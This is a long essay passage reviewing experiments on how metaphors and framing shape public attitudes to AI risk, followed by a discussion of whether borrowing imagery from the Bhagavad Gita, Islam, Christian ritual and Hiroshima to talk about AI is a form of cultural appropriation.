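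Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. In one experiment, two versions of the report differed by a single word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Of those who read "beast", 71% wanted more enforcement, such as police patrols and prison, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The researchers point out that differences of this kind were larger than those between Democrats and Republicans. People usually mentioned the crime figures when asked what had influenced them. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the word affected even people who couldn't remember it.

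Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then failed to find the effect in four experiments, described in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report with no metaphor. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement, whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the failure to one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch programmes. In 2011 people had rated these at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so researchers counted them as enforcement. By 2014 the rating had dropped to 37, perhaps because of news about race and policing. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people read each version and chose as follows:

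| Preferred policy | Read "beast" | Read "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols or prison | 30 | 20 |
| Neighbourhood watch | 15 | 25 |
| Education or jobs | 55 | 55 |

If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 45 people in each group chose enforcement, so the metaphor had no effect. If it counts as reform, 30 people in one group and 20 in the other chose enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the effect reappeared in both their new data and the largest of the four failed experiments.

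Researchers can often rescue a result by changing how they count after a failed replication, so this alone would be weak evidence. But these researchers also ran an experiment in which 521 people chose between two policies, patrols and education, which left nothing to recode. The word still made a difference. They calculated that detecting an effect of this size takes 150 to 200 people in each group, and only one of the four failed experiments was large enough. A single word can probably shift which remedy people prefer, but the effect is modest and depends on which other remedies are listed.

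### One sentence and a few film villains

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing the images people use for AI. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some then read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither.

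The researchers also varied the pictures. People saw no picture, products with the Alexa and Siri assistants, two friendly robots, or film villains (the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films). That made sixteen combinations. Everyone then said how much they supported developing and funding AI, and how much they opposed banning it.

| What people read | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
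|---|---|
| The promise | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| The warning | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the promise and the warning was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily explain. Bingaman and colleagues call the warning a "Pandora's box" frame, after the Greek myth of a container that releases evils into the world when opened. But participants read a plain statement of danger that didn't mention Pandora or a box, so the study tested imagery only through its pictures.

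The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the promise and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning and saw the film villains. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, so the gap of 0.48 is less impressive than it looks. But these are the two combinations one would have predicted to be the extremes, and the statistical test for a combined effect was also significant. Showing the Terminator next to a warning therefore probably makes the warning a little stronger.

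It would be a mistake to conclude that the warning alone did nothing. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to detect a difference reliably:

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of answers ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation here was about 0.93, and the warning lowered support by 0.09 compared with reading neither sentence. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,700 people per group, and Bingaman and colleagues had fewer than 500. They also ran the experiment more than two years before ChatGPT, when most participants had little experience of AI to weigh against a single sentence.

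### Whole articles

Longer texts have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, a similar article on its benefits, or only a definition. Compared with the group that read only the definition, support for developing AI on a seven-point scale was 0.67 points lower among those who read the risk article and 0.24 points higher among those who read the benefit article. The drop was 11% of the scale's length, whereas the one-sentence warning of 2020 moved people by about 2%. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the benefit article didn't reduce it.

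This is good evidence that reading about AI affects people's opinions, at least for a few minutes. But the article dealt with matters such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of writing about extinction. The article also made many points at once, so nobody can tell which of them changed readers' opinions. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply the same check to people who had no article to read, so the groups may not have been equally attentive.

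A master's student at Oxford tested warnings of catastrophe more directly, on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI might cause a global disaster, either because somebody misused it or because it got out of control. One article focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. A fourth group read nothing.

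The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among those who read nothing, 2% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read this article. It also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, although the differences among the three could have been due to chance. People who read the hopeful article found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work.

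This suggests that a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat, may not be enough to win support for a particular law. The evidence is limited because the student wrote only one article in each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways. The student also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

*What the UK public thinks about AI* reports similar evidence from a British test in December 2025, in which people listened to recorded messages and turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. Ratings of a message about an independent regulator rose by 11 to 18 points in every segment of the public during the twelve seconds that described the regulator's powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. People seem to respond well to hearing what somebody could do.

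In a small pilot that included an analogy, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* assigned each of 100 people one of four texts and asked how it had changed their concern about catastrophe, on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

| Text | Average change in concern |
|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control | 1.88 |
| Warnings from experts | 1.52 |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old, to explain superintelligence | 1.36 |
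| An explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence | 1.24 |

The analogy did slightly better than the explanation and worse than the story, but with 25 people per text, differences this large could easily be chance, and a larger experiment might well produce a different ranking of the four texts. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, nobody read a neutral text for comparison, and people judged for themselves how much they had changed.

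### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers can test Emily Bender's accusation that talk of extinction is a distraction. If she is right, hearing about extinction should make people worry less about the harms AI does now.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

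This is strong evidence against the claim that worry about one danger crowds out worry about the other among ordinary readers. The samples were large, so Hoes and Gilardi are unlikely to have missed a sizeable effect. But critics also apply the claim to journalists and legislators. Someone filling in a survey can be very concerned about five things at once, whereas a committee that uses its one hearing of the month to discuss superintelligence can't also use it to discuss biased hiring software. Testing that version of the claim would require tracking how newspapers and parliaments divide their time, which an experiment with headlines can't do.

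The opposite complaint is that talk of present harms distracts from the risk of extinction. The organisers of the next test would rather campaign on present harms, hoping that the resulting laws would also reduce the larger risk.

### Eighteen messages in competition

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

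The method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose. Each person answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four of the eighteen messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, the result for a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

This method prevents people from calling everything "very important", as they often do on ordinary rating scales, but its scores are purely relative. Every question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", so there are as many "most" picks as "least" picks across the eighteen messages. Some messages must therefore score above zero and others below it, even if all eighteen are excellent or all are useless.

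Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade 10%. If most people find the jobs message slightly more compelling, they will keep picking it, and the extinction message could finish last even though it works nearly as well. The test also doesn't measure belief. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but someone with that concern can still find a message about children more moving.

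The themes are also hard to separate from the wording, because each theme had only three messages and one bad message could lower the average considerably. Without a very unpopular message that began "AI was a good therapist", the mental health theme would have scored about zero. Existential risk was more consistently unpopular, ranking last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the public doesn't reject every message about mass death.

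Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explains reactions to AI. They use the third to account for an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which succeeded in making Americans think about nuclear war. They argue that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, an image drawn from memory might work better than one drawn from legend, but their test didn't compare the two.

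Campaigners can reasonably use this result to choose which message to put first. But it is not evidence that warnings of extinction persuade no one, and the Oxford student's experiment suggests that they persuade some people.

### The images people choose themselves

Myra Cheng's "AI is like…" survey recorded the images people came up with themselves, whereas experiments show them an image somebody else has picked. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) sorted 11,790 usable answers, collected between May 2023 and August 2024, into twenty main types. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8% and genies 4%. Gods made up 1%, as did a mixed group of folklore characters that included the devil and the fairy godmother.

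Images of catastrophe were fairly rare, partly because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works. A person who thinks AI works like a search engine may still be afraid of it.

The images people chose were somewhat related to how much they trusted AI. People who called it a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The result for "god" is a problem for anyone who uses "God-like AI" as a warning, because people who volunteered the comparison often meant that AI knows everything, which they seem to have found reassuring. But only 141 people gave this answer, and they weren't reacting to Ian Hogarth's essay.

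The connection was also weak. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor accounted for another 3%, and measures of how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor made AI sound added 6%. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the metaphors caused the trust. Someone who has found a chatbot helpful may both trust it and call it a friend because of that. Over the period, answers that made AI sound human became 34% more common, which may reflect better chatbots rather than a change in how writers described them.

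The British survey asked 2,911 adults to explain AI to a friend. About 24% used images of a human mind or body, 22% of a machine, 11% of something supernatural or from science fiction, and 8% of a fake. Only 2% described AI as a journey, although this was the most common image, at about 19%, in a sample of speeches and statements by politicians, executives and other prominent people. The race metaphor made up about 6% of the images in that sample and almost none of the public's. This suggests that people in power are the main users of the arms race metaphor that worries some researchers, and experiments on ordinary citizens may be testing it on the wrong audience. The percentages depend on generous coding. For example, someone who said that people had "fed" data to AI was counted as describing an animal.

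Journalists may supply some of the public's images. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 55% of news coverage in mid-2020 presented AI as progress and 33% as a runaway danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to use both ideas when they described AI in their own words. They may have learned these ideas from the news, or people who already had opinions about technology may have been more likely to follow technology news.

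### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Very little of this research tests the effect of a metaphor alone. The exceptions are the crime experiments, which change a single word, and the research using pictures of Skynet and Ultron. The other experiments on AI vary whole messages. Many of the people who funded or ran them have a stake in the debate about AI, which is a reason to check their designs but not to dismiss their results.

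FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to testing the effect of metaphors. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute surveyed 7,867 Americans in three waves. In the first wave, participants read a plain definition of AI, a text saying that AI "amplifies" bias, a text saying that it tears data into "shreds" and tapes them back together, or nothing. The subject was bias, not extinction. Only the texts with metaphors explained how biased data causes harm, so any difference between their effects and those of the plain definitions could come from the explanation.

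| Test | What varied | Who paid for it or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | one sentence, and pictures | Charles Koch Foundation |
| Mock news articles of 2024 | whole articles | Georgia State University |
| The Oxford student's articles | tone and some of the content | Lightspeed Grants, a funder of work on existential risk |
| Hoes and Gilardi | headlines | researchers at the University of Zurich |
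| Trippenbach and colleagues | themes and wording | staff of the Seismic Foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank |
| Wilson | whole texts, one with an analogy | Wilson, who favours a mass movement for AI safety |
| FrameWorks Institute | definitions, metaphors and explanations | FrameWorks Institute |

Apparently nobody has tested whether comparing AI to a golem, the Tower of Babel or the atomic bomb affects people's views differently from a literal statement of the same risk. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Everyone would read that a very capable AI might pursue a goal nobody intended and resist being switched off. One group would read only that, and the others would also read that this makes AI like a golem, a demon or a bomb.

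The literal version is hard to write. Thibodeau and Boroditsky considered replacing "beast" and "virus" with "problem" or "horrific problem", and found that this also changed how severe and vivid the sentence seemed. A bomb is more alarming than a golem, so a difference between people who read each metaphor might come from the alarm rather than from anything specific to bombs. Researchers could reduce this difficulty by first asking other people to rate how severe each version sounds, then using versions with similar ratings.

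The most useful question to ask afterwards would be what people want done about AI. Most of the AI experiments measured how worried people were or how far they supported AI or regulation in general. The crime experiments asked which remedy people preferred, and the images of AI should differ most in their effect on that preference. If Maas is right about what each comparison emphasises, readers of the bomb version should lean towards treaties, and readers of the demon version towards a ban or despair. About 400 people per group would be enough, by the rule of thumb above, to detect a ten-point difference in the share choosing a treaty. Four groups would therefore need 1,600 people, fewer than Bingaman and colleagues recruited in 2020. Asking the same people again a month later would also help, since these experiments measured opinions only minutes after people had read or seen something.

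## Is it wrong to borrow from a living religion?

An image can upset the people it came from even if it changes no one's opinion. Skynet and King Midas don't belong to a living religion, but the golem comes from Jewish legend, and the best-known sentence about the atomic bomb comes from the Bhagavad Gita, a scripture that hundreds of millions of Hindus revere. J. Robert Oppenheimer recalled that the Trinity test had made him think of its line "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds". The line has since appeared in television series, comics and films, according to Contingent Magazine. People who compare AI to the bomb now repeat it about AI.

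Philosophers call this kind of borrowing cultural appropriation, meaning the use of a group's symbols, texts or practices by outsiders. Many of them use the term neutrally, without implying that the borrowing is wrong.

### What Krishna tells Arjuna

The Gita is a conversation inside the *Mahabharata*, an Indian epic about a war between two families of royal cousins. Prince Arjuna sees relatives, friends and teachers in the opposing army and refuses to fight. His charioteer is Krishna, a god in human form, who spends most of the poem persuading him to fight. In *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Hijiya (2000) identifies three of Krishna's arguments: Arjuna is a soldier, so fighting is his duty; Krishna decides who will die, so Arjuna should not be attached to the result; and devotion to Krishna will save Arjuna's soul.

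In the eleventh chapter of the Bhagavad Gita, Arjuna asks to see Krishna as a god. He sees a blaze like a thousand suns, and enemy soldiers with their heads crushed between the god's teeth. Terrified, he asks who this is, and Krishna answers in verse 32.

Krishna's word for himself is *kāla*, which usually means "time". The blog Waggish (2020) compared about two dozen of the at least 273 English translations and found "Time" far more common than "Death". Oppenheimer followed the translation by Arthur Ryder, his Sanskrit teacher at Berkeley, which reads "Death am I, and my present task / Destruction". The translator Mani Rao defends this choice in Scroll.in's *Now I am become death, the destroyer of worlds*, noting that Kāla is also a name for Yama, the god of death. "Death" is a fair translation, though it narrows the idea of time, which destroys everyone, including the people who win the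 war.

More seriously, the popular use changes the speaker. Most people who quote the line hear an inventor horrified by what he has become. In the poem, the speaker is a god who isn't horrified, and he goes on to tell Arjuna that the enemy captains "are already slain by me; Be you the instrument". A campaigner who quotes the line to make AI developers stop is therefore quoting a speech that persuaded a reluctant man to go ahead. The closer parallel would be an engineer with misgivings who decides that building the system is his job and that what happens afterwards is beyond his control.

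Hijiya argues that Oppenheimer took roughly this lesson from the Gita. Oppenheimer told the staff at Los Alamos in November 1945, "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." He also left the decision about using the bomb to politicians, and barred a petition against dropping it on a Japanese city from circulating at Los Alamos. Hijiya admits that his evidence is circumstantial, because Oppenheimer never said the Gita had led him to build the bomb. Deccan Herald's *The Gita neither inspired nor is culpable for the atom bomb* rejects the idea outright. Oppenheimer may not even have thought of the line that morning. The earliest printing Hijiya found of the variant with "shatterer" instead of "destroyer" dates from 1948, and according to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, Oppenheimer's brother remembered only "it worked".

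Hindus disagree about what Krishna wants. Gandhi read the Gita's war as an allegory of the struggle in every human heart, while an Indian nationalist cited the text in 1897 to justify assassinating imperialists. An outsider can't look up the correct interpretation, but verse 32 isn't a weapon-maker's confession in either of these readings.

### What the protesters objected to

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023. TheWrap's *‘Oppenheimer’ Draws Outrage in India Over Bhagavad Gita Reading During Sex Scene* describes how Oppenheimer's lover, Jean Tatlock, takes a copy of the Gita from his shelf during a pause in sex. She has him read the famous line aloud, and they continue. Uday Mahurkar, a senior official at India's Central Information Commission, wrote to Nolan that the scene was "a direct assault on religious beliefs of a billion tolerant Hindus" and urged him to remove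 it. DW's *'Oppenheimer' sex scene sparks outrage in India* reports that the Vishva Hindu Parishad, a right-wing Hindu organisation, also wanted it cut.

Mahurkar objected to the sexual setting in which the film quoted the Gita, not to an American physicist quoting it or to its connection with the bomb. He told an Indian news agency that the book "sends out powerful and meaningful messages to the entire world", as AsAmNews (2023) reported, and asked how anyone could demean it this way. Atheist Republic quotes a Twitter user who said that Hindus had been celebrating the film's mention of the Gita but were angered by the sexual setting.

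American Kahani's *Tempest in a Teapot* reports that most of the objections came from India's Hindu right and that most Hindu Americans took no offence. The film earned about 300 million rupees in India in two days, but neither ticket sales nor hashtags measure how many believers felt hurt.

People who object to a borrowing like this may be making any of four complaints, and each needs a different answer.

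| Complaint | In the case of the Gita | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker has misread the text | A god says the words to send a man into battle, but people hear an inventor's remorse | Quoting more of the passage |
| The wrong person is speaking | A physicist outside the religion has become the best-known interpreter of its scripture | Permission from believers, or more attention to their own interpretations |
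| The use hurts believers | The film puts a holy book into a sex scene | Evidence that few believers mind, or a different setting |
| The speaker treats the sacred as a tool | People use the line only to sound grave | Taking Krishna's argument seriously |

Anyone can check a charge of misreading by opening the book. Philosophers have argued mostly about hurt and about who may speak.

### Offence, power and intimacy

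The philosopher James Young thinks that most appropriation in the arts is harmless. His main worry is profound offence, which strikes at people's moral sensibilities and not just their taste. As Nguyen and Strohl summarize his position in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, widespread offence of this kind is a reason to think an act is wrong, and the reason becomes decisive if members of the group widely agree and nothing important enough counts against it. One of Young's examples is a mural in British Columbia's parliament buildings that shows a bare-breasted Indigenous woman helping to build a colonial fort.

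Quoting the Gita line when discussing AI easily passes Young's test, since even Mahurkar was glad for the world to hear the book's messages. The film scene is a closer case because Young counts misuse of something sacred as one source of offence, as Stear explains on a philosophy blog. But the evidence doesn't show wide agreement among Hindus, and Young would also consider Nolan's artistic reasons. A weakness of Young's test is that it depends on how people react, and a well-organised political group can make a reaction look bigger than it is.

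Matthes (2018), in *Cultural Appropriation and Oppression*, looks at power instead. He thinks appropriation is wrong when it expresses or worsens a group's marginalization, for example by silencing, misrepresenting or exploiting its members. This explains why hardly anybody objects when a colonized people adopts a European style. His earlier paper, *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (2016), quotes the filmmaker Loretta Todd, who said that appropriation also happens when "someone else becomes the expert on your experience".

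On this view, the answer for the Gita depends on the country. Hindus are a large majority in India, so a senior official there is hardly a marginalized voice. The South China Morning Post's *India’s Hindu hardliners slam Oppenheimer sex scene featuring holy book* connects the protests with the hardline rhetoric that has grown since Narendra Modi's Hindu-nationalist government took office in 2014. In the United States, however, Hindus are a small minority, and many of their neighbours probably know no other line of the Gita. Rao calls the film's quotation "fourth-hand", because the film is based on a book about a scientist who cited a translation. Elsewhere in the poem, Krishna says that he is memory, patience and the flowery spring. Repeating the line to describe AI adds slightly to the impression that the Gita is a book about mass destruction. The harm is mild, and a sentence of context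 would prevent most of it.

Nguyen and Strohl compare large groups to couples. A couple can keep their love letters private without giving a reason, and others should respect that. Similarly, a group whose members feel united by some practice can ask outsiders to leave it alone. If a priest asks that only Catholics take Communion, an atheist tourist who takes it anyway does something wrong, even if nobody can point to harm. But a group can also open its practices to everyone, just as a couple can publish their letters.

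Nguyen and Strohl think that when members of a group disagree about borrowing, outsiders shouldn't automatically defer to the strictest members. In 2015, protesters got the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston to stop letting visitors try on kimonos in front of a Monet painting. A Japanese broadcaster had supplied the kimonos, and Japanese counter-protesters defended the exhibit. Nguyen and Strohl take no side on the kimonos.

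Believers have translated the Gita, preached from it and given it away for generations, so an outsider who quotes it does not expose anything private. A request not to use it in sex scenes could still carry weight if most Hindus supported it.

Each of these theories has its critics. Matthes objects that, on Nguyen and Strohl's account, even the Ku Klux Klan could expect outsiders to give some weight to its wishes about its rituals. In *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, Dodd (2021) argues that a group can be mistaken about whether somebody has breached its intimacy. Young (2021), in *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts*, thinks neither Matthes nor Nguyen and Strohl have made their case. Still, all three theories would allow a careful speaker to quote the Gita about AI.

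### The case for borrowing freely

Other writers think the complaint is misguided. Malik (2017), in *Cultural Appropriation and Secular Blasphemy*, likens it to the old charge of blasphemy, which also put certain words and images off limits. The comparison fits the film protest well, since Mahurkar was complaining of something close to actual blasphemy. Gutmann (2026) objects that people who complain of appropriation must assume that a group collectively owns its culture. Matthes can answer this objection because his theory relies on facts about power, not on ownership.

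The Gita's history gives defenders of borrowing a better argument. The poem shares verses with another Sanskrit scripture, the Katha Upanishad. Hijiya cites the scholar Eric Sharpe, who argues that the Gita reached its exalted position in India only after the 1880s. Gandhi first read it as a law student in London, in Edwin Arnold's English translation, after two English acquaintances asked him to study it with them. T. S. Eliot later worked Krishna's advice into *Four Quartets*. If non-Hindus had been barred from translating and discussing the book, Gandhi might have come to it much later. Beth Singler made the general point to Brickell that "nothing emerges from nothing" in religious and cultural ideas, including ideas about creation from nothing.

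This is a convincing argument against forbidding outsiders to borrow, but it doesn't excuse borrowing carelessly. Gandhi studied the Gita for decades, whereas a speaker who takes nine words from a film has learned almost nothing about the Gita. The claim that scripture addresses everyone also needs care here, because Krishna is talking to a soldier on a battlefield and teaches that people of different classes have different duties. Somebody who applies the speech to a software engineer has to explain why the engineer is in Arjuna's position.

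### Butlerian jihad

Opponents of AI sometimes call for a "Butlerian jihad", a phrase that borrows from Islam by way of science fiction. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), the jihad was an ancient revolt against thinking machines that left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind". Plough's *Maniacal Visions* traces the name to Samuel Butler, whose satire *Erewhon* (1872) discussed whether machines might develop minds. In the slide *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, the Cambridge computer scientist Crowcroft asks how to combat harmful AI and answers with a link to an article on the Butlerian jihad. He was probably at least half joking, since his next line suggests that research might do instead.

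In Islam, jihad means striving in God's cause. It can be a struggle against one's own faults or an armed struggle, and jurists have argued for centuries about the rules for the armed kind. The slogan keeps only the war. It also simplifies Herbert's novel, in which a character explains that people handed their thinking over to machines, and that this let other people with machines enslave them. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* says the ban is "not for the reasons you may think". The danger the character describes is closer to Pope Leo's worry about a few people controlling AI than to a superintelligence with its own goals.

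Matthes's theory gives a stronger objection here than it does for the Gita. Muslims are a minority in the United States and most of Europe, where many people already associate "jihad" with terrorism, and a slogan about destroying an enemy reinforces that association. Young would probably not object to the slogan unless somebody showed that it offended many Muslims. Nguyen and Strohl would want to know whether Muslims had asked outsiders to stop using it. In *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025), however, Syed Mustafa Ali traces the origins of Herbert's idea and considers whether it could help to motivate a response to AI rooted in Islamic culture.

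Calling for a "Butlerian Jihad" also has a practical drawback, whatever Muslims think of the phrase. Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* describes air strikes on data centres as a "jihad-like" option. Campaigners who want a treaty with inspections already have to explain that they are not calling for violence, and a slogan about holy war makes this harder.

### The Secular Solstice

On December 6, 2025, nearly 500 people filled a theatre in Berkeley for the Secular Solstice, a winter ritual with a live band and a 28-person choir. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that the lights dimmed as the songs and speeches became more sombre. Then Raymond Arnold, the event's founder, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He meant that AI might soon kill everyone, and that this could be the last Solstice.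 The lights came back up during the songs that followed.

Arnold, a former Catholic who now helps to run LessWrong, held the first Solstice in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. According to Secular Solstice, the event's website, they put out their lamps one by one until a single candle remained, then put that out and sat in the dark before lighting everything again. AI has become more prominent since then. Secular Solstice's speech *Solstice Then And Now* says that the end of the world has looked closer to many participants each year since ChatGPT's release, and that the ritual now has more pieces about making the most of limited time.

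The Solstice borrows the form of a church service without belief in God. Nguyen and Strohl's theory gives Christians little ground for complaint, because a group can claim only practices that are distinctively its own, and people everywhere light candles and sing together. Christians would have a stronger claim against an imitation of Communion. Matthes would also see no wrong, since Christians are not a marginalized group in California. *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, written by a Christian who does not expect to change the event's story, criticizes that story but does not accuse the event of theft.

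A gathering in New Zealand is a harder case. In *Creating My Own Winter Solstice Celebration*, someone who left the church, moved abroad and now lives in New Zealand describes combining Arnold's ritual with practices from Matariki, the Māori new year. The Māori are a colonized people, so Matthes's questions about power and permission apply fully. But Matariki has been a public holiday since 2022, and Māori experts who advised the government on it wanted all New Zealanders to take part. Joining a public celebration is therefore easy to defend, but rewriting a particular Māori prayer to be about AI would need permission from people entitled to give it.

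The Berkeley service rewrote the words of a Christian, C. S. Lewis. In 1948 he wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible and human things, and he listed praying first. The AI safety researcher Robert Miles read an adapted version in which the AI finds people "working or teaching, singing, playing with children, calling our elected representative". Lewis's advice about courage still works quite well in this version. However, he went on to argue that nature cannot be all there is, and that people who think it is have no good answer to the end of the world, with or without a bomb. An audience of atheists heard the comforting part of an essay that argues against their own view. As with the Gita, a listener would have to read the rest to find that out.

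Arnold and many participants seem entirely sincere, rather than using the sacred as a tool. One of the choir's directors told Religion News Service that the event felt "like something sacred to me, in a way", and others found it healing. The more troubling possibility is that the ritual persuades people without giving them reasons. The same Christian critic complains in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* that speakers had increased concern about extinction "not by arguing for this belief but by treating it as common knowledge". This is a fair criticism of any service that includes a forecast. People can't easily ask for evidence during a hymn, and someone who becomes more frightened because 500 others were singing has learned nothing new about AI. Believers can misuse their own scripture in the same way, as Peter Thiel's Christian critics accuse him of doing.

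Arnold seems to have seen some of the danger. He wrote afterwards that it had been important to hold a Solstice about AI pessimism once, but that he didn't think it would be healthy to make that the point of the event every year.

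## Is it wrong to borrow from Hiroshima and other memories of war?

In May 1955, 25 young women from Hiroshima, who had been schoolchildren when the atomic bomb burned them, flew to California so that American surgeons could treat their scars. *The political implications of Hiroshima's scarred "maidens"* (Wellerstein, 2026) describes how four women gave a speech at the airfield about the dangers of the hydrogen bomb, which made many of those involved uncomfortable. The speech used the victims of one bomb to warn about a worse one. People who mention Hiroshima when they warn about AI do much the same, but AI has far less in common with the atomic bomb than the hydrogen bomb did.

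The bombs killed 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of 1945, according to *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026). *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' national organisation, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024 and plans to decide by next summer whether to dissolve. The survivors, known as hibakusha, are now more than 86 years old on average, so little time is left to ask them about comparisons between AI risk and the bombings.

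### Under the mushroom cloud

Toki (2023), who teaches young people about disarmament, complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that stories about nuclear weapons have come mostly from "those who saw the mushroom cloud from afar or above". Keiko Ogura, who was eight when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, sometimes begins her testimony by showing a photograph of the cloud and telling her audience that she was underneath it.

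Some families see the mushroom cloud almost as a grave. The artist Kawano (2023), whose grandfather was in a basement half a mile from the centre of the explosion, writes in *My Reason for Not Watching Oppenheimer (A Perspective from Hiroshima)* that the cloud "contained the flesh and bones of our grandparents".

The complaint applies to much of the talk about AI. The episodes that people borrow most often are Fermi's bets at the Trinity test, Compton's supposed limit and Oppenheimer's line from the Gita, and all of them are about the physicists. A visitor who heard Ogura speak, writing in NTI's *Reflections on My First Visit to Hiroshima*, had a similar impression of American history books, which seemed to her more interested in the policymakers than in the people they bombed. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit.)

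The viewpoint a writer chooses affects the argument as well as how respectful the comparison is. An engineer who sees himself as Oppenheimer will wonder whether he should build the technology. Someone who imagines living in Hiroshima is more likely to ask why strangers were making that decision for her. Most people on Earth could reasonably ask the same question about superintelligence.

Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* contains no scene in Hiroshima or Nagasaki. He defended this by saying he had kept to the point of view of Oppenheimer, who learned of the bombing from the radio. Toshiyuki Mimaki, a leader of Nihon Hidankyo, said he had kept waiting for the film to show the bombing of Hiroshima. Toki accepts that showing the horror wasn't the film's main purpose and that the film got young people talking about nuclear weapons, but she fears that the omission makes the bomb seem less horrific than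 it was. Kawano refused to see the film. She asks who is telling the story, who is silenced, and who the storyteller assumes is watching.

Adding pictures of burned children might not have satisfied her, because she also asks how an artist can show such things without retraumatizing people. So a speaker can wrong the victims by leaving them out or by putting them on display.

Kawano reports another objection, about grammar. In Hiroshima in 2016, Barack Obama said that "death fell from the sky". Haruko Moritaki, whose family includes hibakusha, answered that death didn't fall, because the United States dropped a bomb on people. Warnings that "AI could kill everyone" likewise leave out the people who build it, even if the AI would be acting against their wishes.

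*Oppenheimer* opened in the United States on the same day as *Barbie*. Fans called the pair "Barbenheimer" and made pictures such as Barbie with a mushroom cloud for hair, and *Barbie*'s official American account replied cheerfully to some of them. Many Japanese users protested under the hashtag #NoBarbenheimer. A few posted jokes about the September 11 attacks so that Americans would know how it felt. The Japanese branch of Warner Bros., the studio behind *Barbie*, publicly criticized its head office, which apologized.

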